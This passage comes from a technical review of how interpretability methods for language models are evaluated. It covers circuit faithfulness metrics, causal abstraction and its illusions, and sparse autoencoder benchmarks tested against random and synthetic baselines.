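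Lawrence Chan, another co-author, used causal scrubbing to check an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and the explanation held up quite well. Other researchers used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two public interpretability challenges. Explanations therefore did not always score poorly, but these networks were far simpler than a working language model.

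Redwood's successor to causal scrubbing was narrower. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., April 2023) introduced a way to test whether a behaviour depends only on a chosen set of paths through a network, and applied it to induction heads again. A claim about paths does not have to specify what information each path carries, so it is easier to state and test but explains less. Most of the earlier induction hypotheses had already been claims of this kind.

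Later work has treated causal scrubbing as one option among several. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a general theory of methods that intervene on a model. *ScrubID identifiability aware auditing for mechanistic interpretability* presents a circuit-checking tool that supports causal scrubbing, but the paper reports results only for ordinary activation patching.

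Redwood, which developed causal scrubbing, therefore abandoned it, and researchers built parts of it into other methods, but it was not refuted. Redwood had described most of its known failures when it published the method. Those failures show that a high score does not prove a hypothesis, but they do not show that the scores are useless. The amount of computation was probably a smaller reason for abandoning the method, since its exponential growth is a worst case and Shlegeris complains only of the effort of implementation. Causal scrubbing was meant to replace ad hoc evaluations, but in August 2024 the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* reported that most interpretability studies still used them.

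## 2022–2026: scoring circuits by intervening on the model

As causal scrubbing fell out of use, researchers usually evaluated circuits with a simpler test, in which they keep the circuit, ablate the rest of the model and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues set out criteria for this test in 2022 with their name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, and later critics have mostly used the same circuit to look for the test's weaknesses.

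### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

According to Wang and colleagues, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice in the sentence about Mary and John, others make later heads ignore the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

"Interpretability in the Wild" (2022) measured how well GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next word, and the paper's metric, the logit difference, is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of sentences.

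To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps, for example, the information that a name should come next. Write F(C) for the circuit's average logit difference, F(M) for the full model's, and "\ K" for the additional removal of a set of heads K. The three criteria are:

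- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness is meant to detect redundancy. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one. Either circuit alone is a perfectly faithful explanation. But if a researcher removes that circuit from both the explanation and the model, nothing is left of the explanation, while the model still works. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because "backup" heads compensated.

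The circuit has too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced small gaps, but a search that chose heads one at a time to widen the gap found one of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit failed this hardest completeness test. It passed the minimality test, though some heads changed the result by little more than 1% of the full logit difference.

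Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the correct answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete explanation. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

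### The normalized score

Many later papers report faithfulness as a ratio:

faithfulness = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

Here m is the performance measure, usually the logit difference, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) took this version from earlier work by Marks and colleagues because it gives 0 and 1 a clear meaning. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model.

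The ratio depends on how well the ablated model does. With a logit difference of 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, the ratio is 0.87 if the ablated model's logit difference is 0, and 2.10/2.56, or 0.82, if it is 1.

The score can also exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m. The circuit favored one continuation of a sentence over another far more strongly than the full model did. Redwood had warned that an explanation tested with causal scrubbing can look too good when it leaves out components that work against the answer. A score well above 1 is a sign that the circuit is missing such components.

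### The same circuit under different ablations

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices a researcher must make in such a test, including what to ablate, what to replace it with and at which word positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then varied the test for the name-completion circuit.

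| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components (edges) instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace activations with those from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more sentences to calculate the average | Higher |
| Use sentences that mention the repeated name first | Higher |
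| Calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average | Much higher |

The effect of taking activations from another sentence was statistically significant for whole heads but not for edges.

The last row concerns only the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating each sentence's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. When the full model barely prefers either name, the percentage can be enormous, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

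Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular word positions but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at those positions, which most closely matches the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. They point out that this result would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit and might have led them to a different one.

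Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices have a right answer, because a circuit described as edges should be tested on edges, and one described at particular positions should be tested at those positions. The replacement value is different because it partly determines what the circuit has to explain. Replacing activations with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that compute it. Replacing them with averages preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names.

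Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of the transformer's edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Swapping in the edge's value from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero makes the output wrong. An earlier study had tested three search algorithms that relied on swaps, but counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit that is correct for swaps and made all three algorithms work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

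The choice of sentences also affects a circuit's score. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched GPT-2 for name-completion circuits containing 5% of the edges. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Because the circuit hardly worked even on two-person sentences, this is weak evidence that GPT-2 handles the two cases differently. But it does show that a score on one set of sentences may predict little about the score on another.

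Comparisons between circuits have the same problem. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs and extracted circuits from different versions of the model. The circuits had few connections in common, sometimes hardly more than chance. They appeared to share many attention heads, but this overlap depended partly on how ties were broken, and it fell sharply when Sheng and Fu chose at random among heads with equal scores.

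### MIB fixes the settings

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, is a shared test that covers name completion, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each input comes with a fixed counterfactual, a changed version of the same input, which supplies the replacement activations. Researchers submit their circuits for scoring on a hidden test set.

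Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that help the model do the task, and others wanted every component that affects it, including those that do harm. MIB has a metric for each. If f(k) is the normalized score of a method's circuit when it may keep a share k of the edges, then

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, both from k = 0 to 1

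CPR stands for integrated circuit performance ratio, and higher is better. CMD stands for integrated circuit-model distance, and 0 is best. MIB approximates both from a series of circuit sizes, starting at 0.1% of the edges, so a method cannot gain from being scored only at a convenient size. A method whose circuits score about 2 at nearly every size gets a CPR of about 2, which looks excellent, and a CMD of about 1, which is worse than that of the random circuits in the table below.

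The most direct way to find a circuit is to patch every edge separately and measure the effect, but this takes too long on large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. EAP-IG improves the estimate by combining several gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does for heatmaps. One version varies the model's inputs, and another varies its activations. The table shows results for name completion. The last column gives the probability that a method ranks a correct edge above an incorrect one (0.5 is chance), measured on a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a known circuit.

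| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP with averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP with counterfactuals | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

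The version of EAP-IG that varies the inputs had the best average CPR and CMD across the benchmark. Methods that searched with counterfactuals beat those that searched with averages, which Mueller and colleagues had expected because MIB also scores with counterfactuals. On the known circuit, however, EAP did slightly better with averages. Information flow routes, which compares activations without intervening on the model, did as well there as the overall winner. Patching every edge had the best CMD on GPT-2 but scored below random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many.

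The last column is the only one that measures whether a method found the right edges, and it agrees only partly with the others, though one model and one task are not much evidence. MIB makes results comparable between papers, which they rarely were before, but it does not establish that its settings are the right ones.

A competition at the BlackboxNLP workshop later tested new methods on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. A method that dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples had especially good CMD scores. A combination of four existing methods had the best CPR scores. The organizers found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric.

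### Faithfulness can prefer the worse of two circuits

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether faithfulness can at least be used to identify the better of two circuits of the same size. They started with published circuits for four tasks and the known circuits of ten small models. They altered each circuit by removing randomly chosen components, from a single one up to 75% of the circuit, and adding the same number from elsewhere in the model. The published circuit for name completion has 963 edges, and this procedure produced 180 altered versions of it. No search algorithm was involved, so any wrong choice had to come from the evaluation itself.

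The faithfulness score was how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. The second score was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, always under resampling ablation, which substitutes activations from other prompts. A pair of circuits counted as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score matched the full model's answers less often on the second set.

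The table shows the share of misranked pairs for two tasks. The figures in brackets are the average loss in behaviour among those pairs, in percentage points. In the year task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" with a later year, and behaviour means the share of valid answers.

| Pairs compared | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, published vs altered | 4.4% (0.33) | 33.9% (6.60) | 3.9% (1.52) |
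| Names, altered vs altered | 6.1% (2.75) | 24.7% (6.27) | 19.5% (14.99) |
| Years, published vs altered | 1.7% (0.33) | 1.7% (0.33) | 55.6% (26.15) |
| Years, altered vs altered | 4.4% (1.21) | 6.2% (1.09) | 53.4% (25.52) |

Replacing activations with averages, as Wang and colleagues had done for the name task, misranked a third of the pairs that included their circuit. Replacing them with zeros misranked only 3.9% of the same pairs. But zeros also misranked a fifth of the pairs of altered circuits, with much more serious errors, and more than half of all pairs on the year task, so they are not the safer choice.

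Geng and colleagues found the same problem in circuits produced by four automated search methods. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of each method's pairs on the four published tasks. The average losses from these mistakes were small, at one to two percentage points. Two other scoring formulas, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, misranked pairs about as often.

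They attribute the misrankings to signals that the components inside a circuit still receive from outside it. Replacing those signals makes the circuit compute under conditions that never occur in the intact model, and a worse circuit may happen to perform better under them. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals at the same places in both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that also corrected the ranking on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming connections was enough. However, the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and a sample of misranked pairs cannot show how often restoring signals would make a correct ranking wrong.

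Geng and colleagues judged behaviour under resampling, which favoured resampling in the comparison because it was both the test and the standard. Some of the high misranking rates for averages and zeros therefore reflect only disagreement between interventions. Resampling still misranked some pairs, but many of these were close. In the experiment with altered circuits, it made 2,879 misrankings on the four published tasks, and in 333 of them the chosen circuit was worse by five points or more. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism, so their results show that selecting by faithfulness can favour the circuit that behaves worse, but not that it favours the wrong mechanism.

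### Looking for a variable inside the model

A circuit shows which components matter but not what they compute. Causal abstraction tests a claim about the computation. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches one of its variables to part of the model's activations, and checks whether making the equivalent change to each has the same effect on the output.

Mueller and colleagues give the example of carrying a one in addition. For 17 + 25, the algorithm carries a one and outputs 42. For 30 + 47, it carries nothing. If the researcher runs the algorithm on 17 + 25 but takes the carry from 30 + 47, the output is 32. The researcher then makes the same swap in the language model, replacing only the activations that supposedly hold the carry. The model should also answer 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

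Finding the right part of the activations is difficult. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by training a rotation of the activation space until swapping a few of the new coordinates has the effect that the algorithm predicts. DAS was generally the best method in MIB's track for locating variables. On Llama 3.1, its accuracy for the carry averaged 54% across layers and reached 65% in the best layer, which only partly supports the carrying hypothesis. In multiple-choice questions, it found the variable for the answer with 94% accuracy on average.

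### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argued that such a swap can succeed even where the model does not use the variable. To patch a single direction v, the researcher takes the activation from input B and changes only the part that lies along v, so that it matches input A:

patched = act_B + (p_A − p_B) × v

Here p_A and p_B are the projections of the two activations onto v, or how far each extends in that direction. For the patch to work, the value along v must differ between the inputs, and changing it must affect the output. Makelov and colleagues showed that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions, a disconnected one whose value differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the rest of the model, and a dormant one that could change the output but has the same value for both inputs.

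For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers and the rest of the model uses only the second. Input A gives (1, 0) and input B gives (−1, 0).

| What the researcher patches from A into B | Patched activation | Number the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First number only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

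Patching along the diagonal direction changes the second number, which the model reads, although replacing the whole activation does not. The patch uses the difference between the two inputs' first numbers to move the second number to a value that neither input produces. Methods such as DAS search for directions whose patches change the output, so they can select the diagonal direction.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2's name-completion task. DAS identified a direction that seemed to hold the position of the names, but the direction was in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to Wang and colleagues' circuit. MLP layers, which alternate with attention layers and process each word position separately, are especially prone to the problem because many directions in their activations have no effect on the next step. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that does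 seem to carry the position of the names, and further experiments on the mechanism supported this. They concluded that subspace patching can work but needs evidence beyond its effect on the output.

The same mechanism may explain why researchers can change a fact in a language model by making a small edit to one layer's weights, even when other tests indicate that the layer does not store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit is roughly equivalent to patching a single direction, so it could work through a dormant pathway.

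Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS, the method their side had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so using it as a filter would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated DAS. They also wrote that the examples had "undoubtedly pushed the field of interpretability forward".

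Both sides accept the algebra but disagree about when a successful patch counts as finding a variable that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues acknowledged another interpretation of the same case, in which the layer contains two real representations of the variable whose effects normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. They thought this unlikely because, they argued, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. The patch alone cannot settle that judgment about plausibility. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the ICLR 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, so the dispute ended less sharply than it began.

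### Maps that can fit a random network

DAS can only rotate the activations, but causal abstraction allows more complicated maps between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that even networks with random weights can pass the test when there is no limit on the map.

A small example shows how a flexible map can do this. Suppose a network receives two bits, p and q, and must compute whether they differ. Its hidden layer assigns each pair an arbitrary number, and its output layer looks up the answer for that number.

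| p | q | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.1 | same |
| 0 | 1 | 2.4 | different |
| 1 | 0 | 9.8 | different |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | same |

One hypothesis is that the hidden layer stores p and q separately and the network compares them later. An unrestricted map can label each activation with its p and q. Changing p from 0 to 1 for the input (0, 1) then means changing the label to (1, 1) and swapping in the matching activation, 0.3. The network then outputs "same", as the hypothesis predicts. Every swap produces the predicted output, so the accuracy is 100%.

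A rival hypothesis is that the hidden layer has already compared the bits and stores the answer. For this hypothesis, the map labels each activation with the answer and p, and again every swap works. The test cannot separate the two hypotheses, because the map supplies the structure that the network is supposed to have under each one.

This argument assumes that different inputs produce different activations, so that the map can use the activation to identify the input. It also assumes that each output the algorithm may require can be produced by some activation. Random networks can meet both conditions, since random weights seldom send two inputs to exactly the same activation. A sufficiently flexible map can then do the computation that the network never learned, much as a complex probe can memorize labels.

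Researchers usually address this by restricting the map, for example to rotations. A rotation could not sort the four arbitrary numbers above into separate variables. But the restricted test depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models store variables along straight directions in their activations. If a model stores a variable in some other way, a correct explanation can fail the test. The restriction also doesn't rule out dormant pathways, since the misleading diagonal in the earlier example is a single straight direction.

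In the BlackboxNLP competition, the only team to enter the variable track added non-linear steps to DAS. On Llama 3.1, average accuracy for finding which country a city is in rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues cited Sutter and colleagues' result, warned that such a method might find variables that are not in the model, and called for more controls. A simpler, much less flexible version did about as well, so the extra flexibility probably did not cause the gain, but neither result shows that the model uses the variables. An obvious control would be to run the same search on a network with random weights.

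### What researchers agree on

Researchers who have closely examined circuit scores agree that a score means little unless the paper specifies the ablation. Miller and colleagues recommend describing the ablation precisely and considering what task the circuit has to perform under it. Sheng and Fu ask for the same precision about how researchers extract and compare circuits. Comparing circuits with random ones is also becoming common. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small, then checked that random circuits of the same size failed and that removing the chosen circuit destroyed the behaviour.

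There are good reasons to report several interventions, but doing so is not yet standard practice. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, released software that reports six checks instead of one score, because the verdict can depend on the ablation. Geng and colleagues' results support this, since the intervention that looked best on one task was the worst on another. But MIB scores every circuit using only counterfactuals, and Khadka also measured faithfulness with only one kind of replacement. Using several scores does not rule out error either. Among the circuits from automated searches on the four published tasks, Geng and colleagues found 1,354 comparisons in which all three of their scoring formulas ranked the worse circuit higher.

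Researchers have not agreed on which replacement value to use, whether a circuit should match the whole model or only the model's helpful components, or how flexible an alignment map may be. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* described the field's standards as still evolving and proposed an evaluation framework with five dimensions.

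## 2023–2026: sparse autoencoder scores against random baselines

Circuit analyses usually divide a model into attention heads, MLP layers or neurons, many of which react to several unrelated things. In 2023, two research groups used sparse autoencoders to divide language models' activations into parts that are easier to name. An SAE processes an activation x in two steps:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

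x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The encoder (W_E and b_E) turns x into h, a long list of non-negative numbers that researchers call latents. The decoder (W_D and b_D) gives each latent a direction and adds up the directions of the active latents to reconstruct x. In the original design, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly.

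### Reconstruction at a given sparsity

Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model, so researchers at first compared SAEs on the two quantities they were trained to optimize. They measured sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on a token, and reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

An SAE that always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A second measure feeds the reconstruction back into the language model and compares its loss, H*, with the loss on the original activations, H, and on zeros, H₀:

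loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

This score can make an SAE look better than it is, because replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much. If H is 2.5, H* is 3.0 and H₀ is 12.5, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss even though the model is noticeably worse.

More active latents make reconstruction easier, so a fair comparison holds their average number (L0) roughly constant. Even then, a good score does not guarantee useful latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct everything with one active latent at a time without explaining anything. A more realistic problem is feature absorption. Suppose one latent detects words that begin with S, and a particular S-word also has its own latent. The SAE can use one fewer active latent by leaving the general one off for that word. The general latent might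 then detect 95% of S-words and miss an arbitrary 5%.

### The eight metrics in SAEBench

SAEBench put eight metrics into one software package. Three of them, not counting reconstruction, became the usual evidence that an SAE had found something meaningful.

Automated interpretability replaces the human reader with a language model. GPT-4o mini reads texts that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. It then gets 14 new texts, of which 4 activate the latent and 10 are random, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The score is its accuracy over 1,000 latents. Always answering "inactive" would be right for about 10 of the 14 texts, or 71%, so a score of 0.8 is only about 9 percentage points above that baseline.

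Sparse probing tests for concepts the researcher chose in advance, such as a profession or a programming language. For each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, it finds the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples and trains a classifier on that latent alone. Other versions use two or five latents.

The causal editing test, RAVEL, measures whether an edit can change one fact without disturbing others. For example, it copies selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make a model place Paris in Japan, then checks whether the model still gives French as the language of Paris. The score averages the share of intended changes that succeed and the share of other facts that stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would make none of the intended changes but preserve all the other facts.

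Two further metrics were largely new. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a false shortcut, such as using gender to predict profession. It zeroes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier per class, zeroes the latents that matter most to one of them, and measures how much more that classifier's accuracy drops than the others'. The remaining metrics cover absorption and unlearning, which means removing dangerous biological knowledge without harming other abilities.

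Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mainly on Google's Gemma-2-2B. The Matryoshka design, which learns coarse and fine concepts together, scored best on five of the eight metrics at the usual sparsities, although it reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs. Widening the SAE improved reconstruction and automated interpretability but made absorption and SCR worse for most designs. The researchers concluded that reconstruction does not reliably predict the other scores, and they chose not to combine the eight into one number because the weights would be arbitrary.

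These results rank SAEs against each other. They leave open how well an SAE would score if the language model had learned nothing.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea behind the 2018 randomisation tests for saliency maps to this question. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

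- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output) left intact
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

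The automated interpretability scores came from a variant called fuzzing, in which a judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are where the latent was active. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar. Loss recovered could not be compared because a random model predicts text very poorly with or without an SAE. The gap between trained and randomised versions was clearer for the smallest model, which fits an earlier finding that automated scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

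However, a random transformer still turns each word into a consistent pattern of activations, as the untrained network in Hewitt and Liang's probing experiment did. Heap and colleagues show why an SAE can find structure in such patterns. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives WDz, a sum of equally few directions. They also found that random layers can make data look sparser than it was, but did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

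The latents in random and trained models differed in a way that the average score did not show. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Latents in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained model became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Some of the trained model's latents responded to many different words but still had accurate descriptions.

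Defenders of SAEs can reply that the labelling pipeline explains part of the result. A latent that fires only on the word "tasks" is easier to describe than an abstract one, so the pipeline may score a random model highly for trivial latents and a trained model poorly for interesting ones. The labels were also sometimes poor. One latent in a random model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", and the labelling model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Heap and colleagues tried only the pipeline's default labelling model and acknowledge that others might behave differently. They also found that very small SAEs got similar interpretability scores despite reconstructing Pythia-1B's activations much worse, which supports the suspicion that the score is insensitive.

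This reply defends SAEs but not the metric. Heap and colleagues accept the distinction and do not claim that SAEs miss what a trained model has learned. Their paper was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* in January 2025. The version for the 2026 ICLR conference has its present title, which is about the scores' failure.

### Synthetic data with known features

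The random-transformer experiment could not show whether SAEs find the right features in a trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

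When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK design explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly. The TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic setting, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

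The paper's first version, from February 2026, summarized this result as SAEs recovering 9% of the true features. The current version limits the failure to three of the four designs and concludes that existing metrics cannot confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK succeeded only because the data was simple, since TopK had no such advantage on real activations. But if so, the other designs may also have failed because of the simple data.

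The experiment shows that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance and still miss most of the features, but not that explained variance is useless for comparing SAEs. On a second synthetic dataset with more realistic structure, Korznikov and colleagues report explained variances of 0.897 for TopK, 0.844 for JumpReLU, 0.799 for BatchTopK and 0.773 for Matryoshka at an L0 of 20. The four ranked in the same order on their measure of feature recovery, with scores of 0.644, 0.441, 0.322 and 0.309.

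### Partly frozen SAEs

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

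In the headline comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for full training on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The interpretability test used equal numbers of activating and random texts, so guessing would score 0.5. No single baseline achieved all these scores. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing and 0.66 on probing.

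The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with all starting directions drawn uniformly at random. (The frozen decoder in the headline figures started from directions that matched the statistics of real activations.)

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, similarity at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
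| Soft-frozen decoder, at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across two language models and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the versions were equal.

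Some of the ties on editing are also uninformative. On layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52, about what an edit that did nothing would get. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and its probe performed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

### Is a soft-frozen decoder a null model?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must stay close to where they started, cannot find real features. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the probability that a given feature lies within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that if this baseline still scores well, the score does not depend on meaningful directions.

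The calculation rules out a close match, but a partial match may be enough. Let u be a latent's starting direction and v any direction at right angles to it. The constraint allows the latent to move to

d = 0.8u + 0.6v

which has a similarity of 0.6 with v. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the latent can learn a great deal about v without breaking the rule. Raising the required similarity to 0.90 or 0.95 reduces the possible match to 0.44 or 0.31, and a fully frozen direction cannot move towards v at all. The editing score falls at each of these steps, from 0.728 to 0.562, which suggests that the permitted movement was doing useful work. Ordinary training does not move the directions very far early on either. After a tenth of the training of a normal JumpReLU SAE, Korznikov and colleagues found similarities still concentrated near 0.8, when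 the SAE already explained 82% of the variance. They take this as a sign that SAEs learn little. It could equally mean that the soft-frozen baseline is close to an ordinary SAE early in its training.

Freezing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn, and two of the three headline metrics depend only on the encoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) demonstrated this dependence by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder so that each latent had the wrong direction. It also tested an SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted to have the same L0.

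| Metric | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made no difference to probing or interpretability, so we would expect a frozen decoder to score well on both. The frozen encoder is a harder test of these two metrics, and it did worse. Its probing accuracy was 0.08 below full training, and only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. Editing does depend on the decoder, and the fully frozen decoder scored well below full training on that metric.

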